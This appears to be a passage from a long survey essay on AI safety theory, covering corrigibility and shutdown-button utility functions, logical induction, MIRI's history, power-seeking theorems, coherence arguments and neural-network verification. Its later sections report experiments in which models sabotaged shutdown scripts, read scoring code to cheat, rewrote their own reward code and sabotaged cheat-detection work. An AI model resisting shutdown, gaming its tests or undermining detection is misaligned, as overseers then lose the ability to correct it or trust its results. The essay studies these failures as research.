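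$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

and $E$ stands for the expected value. The agent thus receives full compensation for the work it will miss. When one adds up the terms for the pressed case, the expected $U_S$ cancels, and what remains is the expected $U_N$ without a press. The agent expects the same score either way, so it will not pay anything to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down properly when the time comes, because $f(a)$ is by then a constant.

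The cancellation also leaves the agent with no reason to preserve obedience in anything it builds. For example, suppose the agent writes software for heavy construction machinery, and adding a stop function lowers its ordinary score by 0.01. Leaving the function out would lower $U_S$ by 1,000 if someone pressed the button, but $f(a)$ would rise by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent leaves it out.

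The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose its job is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected $U_N$ is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected $U_N$ given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might arrange to do something destructive after every low-value outcome, so that people shut it down.

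Soares and colleagues had already rejected two simpler ideas. Adding penalties for deception would make the agent look for kinds of deception that the penalties did not cover. Making the agent uncertain about what people want would help only if the programmers had correctly specified how it should find out. If they had told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, for example, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

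None of this proved that corrigibility is impossible. The theorems cover particular utility functions in a three-step model, and Soares and colleagues assumed a satisfactory definition of "shutting down", which nobody had. They said the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward, added up over time with later rewards discounted, can meet all five criteria across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that safety always outranks the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to modify any goal so that it satisfies every criterion except the one about new agents, and an extension that covers new agents too.

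The criteria have changed too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off. This seems right, so for a decade some of the effort went into meeting a requirement that may have been a mistake.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that digit as it is of the sum. But real reasoners, including any AI system, have to act before they finish the calculation.

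*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent is a price of 30 cents. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of established truths, and the reasoner publishes new prices. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), defines the reasoner as a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time exploits the market. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, given what the prover has established so far, rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed level.

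Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. About a tenth of them turn out to be true, so a trader who buys one share a day gains an average of about 5 cents a day, indefinitely. If the price were 20 cents, a trader could gain about 10 cents a day by selling shares. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better, in which case the prices must come to reflect that method. Among other things, the same requirement makes the probabilities converge, makes them consistent in the limit, and leads the reasoner to trust its own later beliefs. For example, its present price for a statement, conditional on its future price being above 90 cents, is at least about 90 cents. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this self-trust because the beliefs are probabilities.

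The proof that logical inductors exist gives an algorithm for building one. Each day, the algorithm takes a larger number of traders from a list of all the efficient ones, caps their losses, and merges them into a single trader. It then finds prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the definition requires trades to vary continuously with prices. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

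The algorithm finds these prices by trying one list after another, and it has to allow for every combination of truth values that the prover has not yet excluded. With 100 undecided statements there can be $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no means of selecting which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes, so they hardly constrain its beliefs on any particular day.

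Logical induction was probably MIRI's best result. It replaced a long list of vague requirements for good reasoning with one precise condition that a computable process can meet. But the theorem describes what a reasoner could achieve with almost unlimited time, which a trained network doesn't have.

### The critics, and the aim of removing confusion

People questioned MIRI's approach well before deep learning dominated AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that it had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. A tool such as a navigation program works out a route and displays it, but does not drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, replied that a tool that devised plans beyond human understanding would raise many of the same problems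 as an agent, because nobody could check the plans.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky helped to lead, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its technical research. A year later it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the foundation, remained sceptical in 2017. He thought that future systems might learn to reason well from human examples, which would make a formal account of good reasoning unnecessary. He also counted it against MIRI's approach that few machine learning researchers found it promising.

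Richard Ngo's 2018 essay "Realism about rationality" questioned the approach's underlying assumption that intelligence is like momentum, which has a simple definition that yields exact predictions. Ngo suspected that people drawn to MIRI's work tended to make this assumption, and that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is also a useful idea, but predicting which animals will thrive requires a great deal of detail about them and their surroundings. His doubt is close to that of Hendrycks and Woodside, but it applies to minds in general and doesn't depend on anything specific to deep learning.

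MIRI answered that critics had mistaken its purpose. Its researchers wanted to become less confused, and did not expect anyone to install a logical inductor or a shutdown button from one of their papers. The fullest statement of this aim is a 2018 essay, shared in *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), which calls the work "deconfusion". One of its examples is subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have explained what happens, but a student can learn the answer today because Georg Cantor and others worked out the concepts. In another example, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations of electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations.

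The 2014 agenda already described idealised solutions as a source of concepts, so MIRI did not invent this defence after the fact. The defence also fits the corrigibility paper, which explains clearly why a natural repair does not work. But it makes failure hard to recognise. Maxwell's equations predicted new phenomena that others could look for, and Faraday had experiments to guide him. MIRI had no such check on whether its concepts were the right ones for the machines people would eventually build.

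### From new foundations to politics

MIRI began to hedge in 2016 by announcing a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and planning to divide its time about equally between that and the original agenda. It retitled the older overview "Agent Foundations" to tell the two apart, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

In 2017 MIRI started another programme, which looked for new ways to build AI. It sought low-level foundations for optimisation that did not rely on gradient descent, and systems with parts whose reasoning people could follow. This work was closer to engineering than agent foundations was, and MIRI kept most of it secret. The essay that Bensinger shared argued that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding such ideas even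 in their private thinking. In the discussion below the essay, a student planning a dissertation on related problems worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in its annual update that the programme had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Soares said he did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, but that progress had been too slow given how soon he expected human-level AI. A lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, since MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

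This statement concerned the programme of 2017, though people sometimes cite it as an admission that agent foundations had failed. In the same update, MIRI described continuing theoretical work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy as its most interesting public research of the year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the assumption, criticised in AIXI, that an agent has a fixed boundary and fixed channels to the world.

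The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI gave policy and communications priority over research, though research continued. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI explained the change publicly in January 2024. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders had expected.

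### What survives

Agent foundations is now a small field spread over many groups. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers in the field: four on whether agents preserve their own properties when they modify themselves, and six on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people want, and that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.

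Unlike the earlier logical work, Kosoy's approach addresses the kind of question studied in learning theory. A typical result would limit how much worse an agent does while learning than if it had known its environment from the start. Such results usually assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. That is implausible for a machine in the real world, which is far more complicated than anything the machine can represent. AIXI has a version of the same problem. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of them describes a world that contains another AIXI.

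Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A bet that wins £2 on heads and loses £1 on tails gains at least 20p on average, so the agent accepts. If the bet wins only £1, it could lose 20p on average, so the agent declines. In both cases the agent can decide without knowing the exact probability of heads. A hypothesis can likewise describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open, which is a promising approach because real environments are too big to model. Researchers still have to show that agents can learn this way with a reasonable amount of computation, and that any of the theory describes a trained network.

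Work on the Löbian problem also continues. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. Their first theorem assumes that outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and scores the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

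The proof is short because it avoids the hard problem of trusting a later self whose decisions the agent can't foresee. The agent instead chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation. An agent that chooses one action at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a green or red button twice and forget the first press. It wins $10 for pressing green both times and $5 for pressing red both times. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. Demski and colleagues can rule out such failures by assumption, but they call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, and then try weaker ones. They say that theorems like these are a long way from offering much practical advice.

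### Deep learning, the organisation or the problem itself

Deep learning explains much of MIRI's loss of momentum. In 2014 it was reasonable to study agents in general because nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed. Within a few years large networks had become the likely design, and researchers could run experiments on them. Progress in AI also shortened the time MIRI thought it had. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected and confirmed their pessimism.

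But deep learning cannot explain why work on the theorems stalled. Soares and colleagues had a complete mathematical description of an agent that takes three steps and has one button, and they still could not find a utility function that met their criteria. The slowness of logical induction also has nothing to do with neural networks. If deep learning does resist precise description, that would have become an obstacle only after MIRI had solved these problems on paper.

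MIRI itself probably made things worse. A researcher it once paid has since complained of an echo chamber, poor organisation, and too little interest in existing learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. Because MIRI kept the work it began in 2017 secret, outsiders could not correct it or build on it, and they still cannot judge which of Soares's three explanations is right. But a small group at MIRI also produced logical induction, so a general lack of ability is not a good explanation. The same researcher thinks many people wrongly concluded from MIRI's retreat that every approach of this kind was doomed.

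The difficulty of the problem seems to best explain why the theorems stalled. The five criteria for a shutdown button conflict with each other, and the 2025 proof suggests that this conflict is unavoidable for agents with a single reward. Part of the difficulty came from modelling agents as maximisers of one utility function. Soares and colleagues suspected as early as 2015 that they might have to abandon that framework, but they did not know what could replace it.

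## From theorems about ideal agents to trained networks

The shutdown problem starts from the informal claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this claim into a theorem. The proof is sound, but its relevance to trained networks depends on assumptions it doesn't address.

### The theorem

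Suppose an agent must go left or right. If it goes left, it stays in state A permanently. If it goes right, it can settle in B, C or D. A reward function gives each of these end states a number, and the optimal choice leads to the state with the highest number. If the four numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If A represents shutdown, avoiding it is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions drawn this way, and with 999 end states on the right, the share would be 99.9 per cent.

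The general theorem concerns Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each. A reward one step later counts for less by a factor $\gamma$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, from a starting state $s$. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average of this best total over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

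$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction on the right has a power of 0.75, the average highest value of three draws.

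Designers do not choose rewards at random, of course, and one who rewards only A makes going left optimal with certainty. The theorem allows for this by counting rearrangements. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 to the four states. The 10 lands on A in six of them and on the right in the other 18. In general, take any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and all the versions $\mathcal{D}'$ of it that result from permuting the states. If $P_{\mathcal{D}'}$ is the probability that an action is optimal, then

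$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : P_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{right}) > P_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{left})\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : P_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{right}) < P_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{left})\}$$

This requires a symmetry in the environment. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. In the example, swapping A and B is enough. The agent must also have no other route to the states on either side.

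A looser symmetry is enough for agents that maximise long-run average reward, because only the states they can end up in matter. Most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid any given end state, and programmers often represent shutdown as a single end state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

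Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the theorem is far from establishing this, because "power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which could include saving the whales.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the four-state example, we could replace A with ten end states, one for each breed of sheep. Going left would then be optimal with probability 10/13, or 77 per cent, so most agents would choose to count sheep. If that conclusion is right, the danger is easy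 to remove. But a sensible agent would surely not care about the breed, which makes counting states a poor guide to what agents will do. We therefore need to know something about the agent's goals before we can count states.

### Does training produce an optimal policy?

Maier and colleagues explain that a trained network follows an optimal policy only if three kinds of error are all zero. Approximation error arises because the architecture cannot represent the best policy exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the network will encounter. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights. In practice none of these errors is zero, so no realistic network is optimal.

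The optimality assumption turns out not to matter much. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a weaker condition called retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has adjustable settings, and for every setting that leads it to choose shutdown, $n$ rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose something else. If these rearrangements are all different, at least $n$ times as many settings avoid shutdown as choose it. In the four-state example, $n$ is 3. The condition holds even for an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest score, but not for one that shuts down whatever its settings are.

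The "procedure" can be a whole training process, and the "settings" can be the reward function that engineers give it. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare. An early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not redirect it to anything outside. Changing the reward can redirect methods that explore better. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce stronger power-seeking tendencies, although they call the extension to real-world agents speculative. That extension requires that swapping the rewards of two outcomes reliably swaps which one the trained network brings about.

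### Does a network pursue its reward?

In 2022 Turner himself attacked another assumption behind his first theorem, in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, as producing agents that try to maximise reward. Turner thinks this misdescribes what reward does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, when the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, the training program changes the weights by

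$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a reward twice as large makes the change twice as large. The reward appears only in this update, which the training program carries out. The network need not represent it at all.

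Suppose engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The training updates strengthen whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no obvious reason to press it, because its training never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

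One objection is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

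Some theorems show that certain learning methods converge on reward-maximising behaviour, but they require the agent to explore thoroughly, which a robot in the real world could not survive. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern that many other methods do treat reward as a target. Turner's argument is strongest as a refutation of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers by definition, and much less secure as a forecast of what goals networks will have.

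Turner now considers reward-seeking slightly more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may already have representations of it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

Turner has been more critical of his own theorem. Ngo had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because an optimal policy for the real world would be impossibly complex and we would learn nothing about real agents from it. Turner replied that physicists learn from spherical cows. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He is still proud of the mathematics, and he thinks his later theorem with Tadepalli has some chance of applying to realistic training.

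### Are a network's goals spread as the theorem assumes?

If a network learns its own goals, researchers can try to count those goals instead of reward functions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) does this by considering every goal consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

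Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that it cannot return to any state it saw in training, so the training data don't constrain how it values the states it can still reach. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can visit other states repeatedly, and if it cares enough about the future, the repeated rewards add up to more. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of $n$ such states gives a goal that fits the training data equally well but favours staying on. Therefore at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals with a strict preference avoid shutdown, or three-quarters again when $n=3$.

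To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If training picked at random among all the ways of classifying images that fit its training photographs, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that deep learning would do no better than a coin toss on new images. It does much better because training favours some solutions over others, and nobody has shown that training picks evenly among goals either. It could also favour bad goals more than a random pick would, just as training an image classifier can produce one that recognises sofas instead of its intended target.

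Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could, in principle, have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done increases the number of ways his values could be bad, but it doesn't make them more likely to be bad. Thorstad also infers that a superintelligent system would probably learn to prefer shutdown to harming people, which is more optimistic than the evidence warrants, but his criticism of the counting doesn't depend on that inference.

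Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful recent defence of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He studies agents that maximise expected utility in any finite sequence of choices, without assuming that rewards accumulate step by step. He concludes that there is some truth to the idea, but that in many situations one can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, which limits what the idea can predict. It predicts more when an agent could get close to absolute power, because an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals.

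### Coherence theorems

Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility by assumption. Many people in AI safety have thought that theorems could justify this assumption for any sufficiently capable system. The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, and proves that an agent acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

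1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of Z.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

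The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them will lose money. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that any inconsistencies left in a very intelligent machine may be too subtle for people to notice, so we might as well treat its preferences as coherent.

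The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents can be exploited unless they maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and the arguments that are about it need extra assumptions. Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, they would now choose the egg and the dollar. They have a gap in their preferences, so no utility function describes them.

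Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But they can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every such scheme without ever requiring the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. Some readers objected that the famous theorems do exist and concern a kind of coherence, but this is an objection to the paper's title and doesn't affect the argument.

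Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, raised a different problem, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, still disputes Shah's conclusion, arguing that coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goals. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how systems develop, which the theorems do not cover.

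The description becomes informative once we restrict what the utility function can depend on, for example to fruit and money, and test whether the function predicts choices we did not use to construct it.

### Preferences and reward-seeking in language models

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, had each model choose between two at a time, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities described its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the fruit example. Some of the preferences were unintended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States.

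But these models had to pick one outcome from every pair, so the experiment could not detect the gaps that Thornley describes. When Ariba Khan and colleagues at MIT repeated the comparison of lives that year and let GPT-4o say it had no preference, much of its apparent ranking disappeared. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is real, but part of it may come from how they asked. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence that a model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

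Palisade Research, a non-profit, came closer to testing the power-seeking theorem itself. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave several models a series of easy mathematics problems and control of a computer. Partway through, each model saw a warning that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When the researchers explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

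The direction of o3's behaviour fits the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain why one model resisted 26 times as often as another, because its conclusion depends only on the environment, which was the same for all three models. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance vanished. Most of it therefore probably came from interpreting the instruction to finish too zealously, rather than from a general drive to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because real instructions are often ambiguous too.

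The evidence on reward is similarly mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which may explain the difference. In one attempt, instead of writing a faster program as instructed, it found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and submitted that.

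Turner calls this specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to get a high score. It doesn't show that the system values the reward itself, because a system that aimed only to pass the test would do the same. Tampering with the reward is better evidence, but it has been much rarer. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first by flattery and later by more blatant cheating. The model then rewrote its own reward code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials.

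A later Anthropic experiment, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, bears more directly on whether reward determines goals. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on the tests in certain programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. It learned to cheat, and then behaved badly in other settings too. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In another run, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost constantly and was rewarded for it, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The scoring was the same in both runs, but the resulting dispositions were very different. That supports Turner's view of reward, and it is a problem for any theorem that infers what a network will do by counting reward functions.

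### Hypothesis, warning or prediction

The power-seeking theorem settled one dispute by showing that an agent can avoid shutdown without valuing survival. Sceptics had argued that a machine would resist shutdown only if people gave it something like a survival instinct, and that to expect otherwise was to treat machines as human. The four-state example is enough to refute this, because an agent there can avoid shutdown simply by preferring another state. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a system will accept shutdown merely because nobody trained it to resist. This warning is useful whether or not the fraction 3/4 means anything.

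The theorem also suggested a hypothesis for researchers to test once they had suitable systems. The behaviour should appear when the agent can plan, it cares about the distant future, and shutdown closes off options that other actions leave open. Palisade's experiment would have been worth running without the theorem, since the informal argument is older, but the theorem makes it clearer which conditions to vary.

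Predicting whether a trained network will seek power would require a probability for each goal that training might produce. Those probabilities depend on the data and on how the network generalises, which is where the theory of deep learning is weakest. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, is about right on which results are established and which questions remain open. It counts power-seeking as proved or measured for optimal policies, for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and in small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

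## Proofs about networks and their limits

Nobody can yet predict which goals training will produce, but once training is over, the network's weights are known and people can try to prove something about it directly. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a system meets a written specification, doesn't require a theory of how training produced the network. The proof also covers every input in the specification, including rare ones that hardly affect average performance.

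### How to prove a property of a network

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition the output must meet for all of them. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the inputs could be all images in which each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.01 of its value in one photograph of a cat. The condition could be that the probability of "cat" stays above one half. There are too many of these images to test one by one, so a verifier tries to prove that none of them violates the condition.

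The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take. If a unit adds two brightness values, one between 0.29 and 0.31 and the other between 0.49 and 0.51, its total lies between 0.78 and 0.82. The verifier uses these limits to calculate limits for the next layer, and so on up to the output. If the lower limit on the probability of "cat" is above one half, the proof is complete.

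The limits are always valid, but they are often too wide. Take a tiny network with two of the usual units, which turn negative totals into zero. Engineers call this function ReLU. The network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives $y$ a maximum of 2. In fact $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$, so its maximum is 1. The interval method misses this because it treats the units as independent, although they can never both be positive. If the specification requires $y$ to stay below 1.5, the network meets it but the interval method cannot prove it.

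One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, the second unit is off and $y = x$. If $x$ is negative, the first unit is off and $y = -x$. The network is linear in each case, so it is easy to calculate that the maximum is 1 in both. But every unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units can give up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is far too many to check one by one.

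Verifiers avoid most of these cases by splitting one unit at a time and recalculating the limits. This often settles other units too, as in the example. Verifiers can also drop any branch in which the limits already prove the property.

Sloping limits also help. When a unit's total $z$ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) is never above the line $(z+1)/2$. Adding the lines for $x$ and $-x$ gives $(x+1)/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1$, which is the exact maximum of ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), found without any splitting. In deeper networks these lines leave gaps that tend to grow from layer to layer, so the best tools combine them with splitting. The winner of the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) works this way and also adjusts the lines automatically to tighten the result.

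### What the hardness theorems rule out

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a specification. The problem is hard because such networks can encode logic puzzles. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all are 0. A network can combine thousands of these conditions, and an input that satisfies all of them is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which is probably impossible.

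Like Blum and Rivest's theorem about training, this is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. If the limits fix every unit as on or off, the network is linear over the whole set of inputs, and the proof takes one easy calculation. Engineers can also train networks with the aim of making them easier to verify. CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can train robust networks as well as verify them.

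Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of harmful programs. Given any harmless program $P$, they could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and does something harmful if $P$ finishes. The detector would then reveal whether $P$ finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

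But people do not need to verify every program. They can write a program and its proof together, and a checker can reject any program without a proof. According to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA put formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, into real machines such as a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attack by expert testers.

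Rice's theorem does not apply to one pass through the cat-and-dog classifier. The calculation always finishes, and there are only finitely many possible photographs, so in principle a computer could try them all. The theorem becomes relevant when a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, as an idealised agent can. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for all such agents.

### Is alignment mathematically impossible?

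Two papers from 2025 make much stronger claims. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five arguments that machine learning cannot produce safe AI. One is a version of the hardness result above. Another is that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that weights chosen at random would have no chance of giving one.

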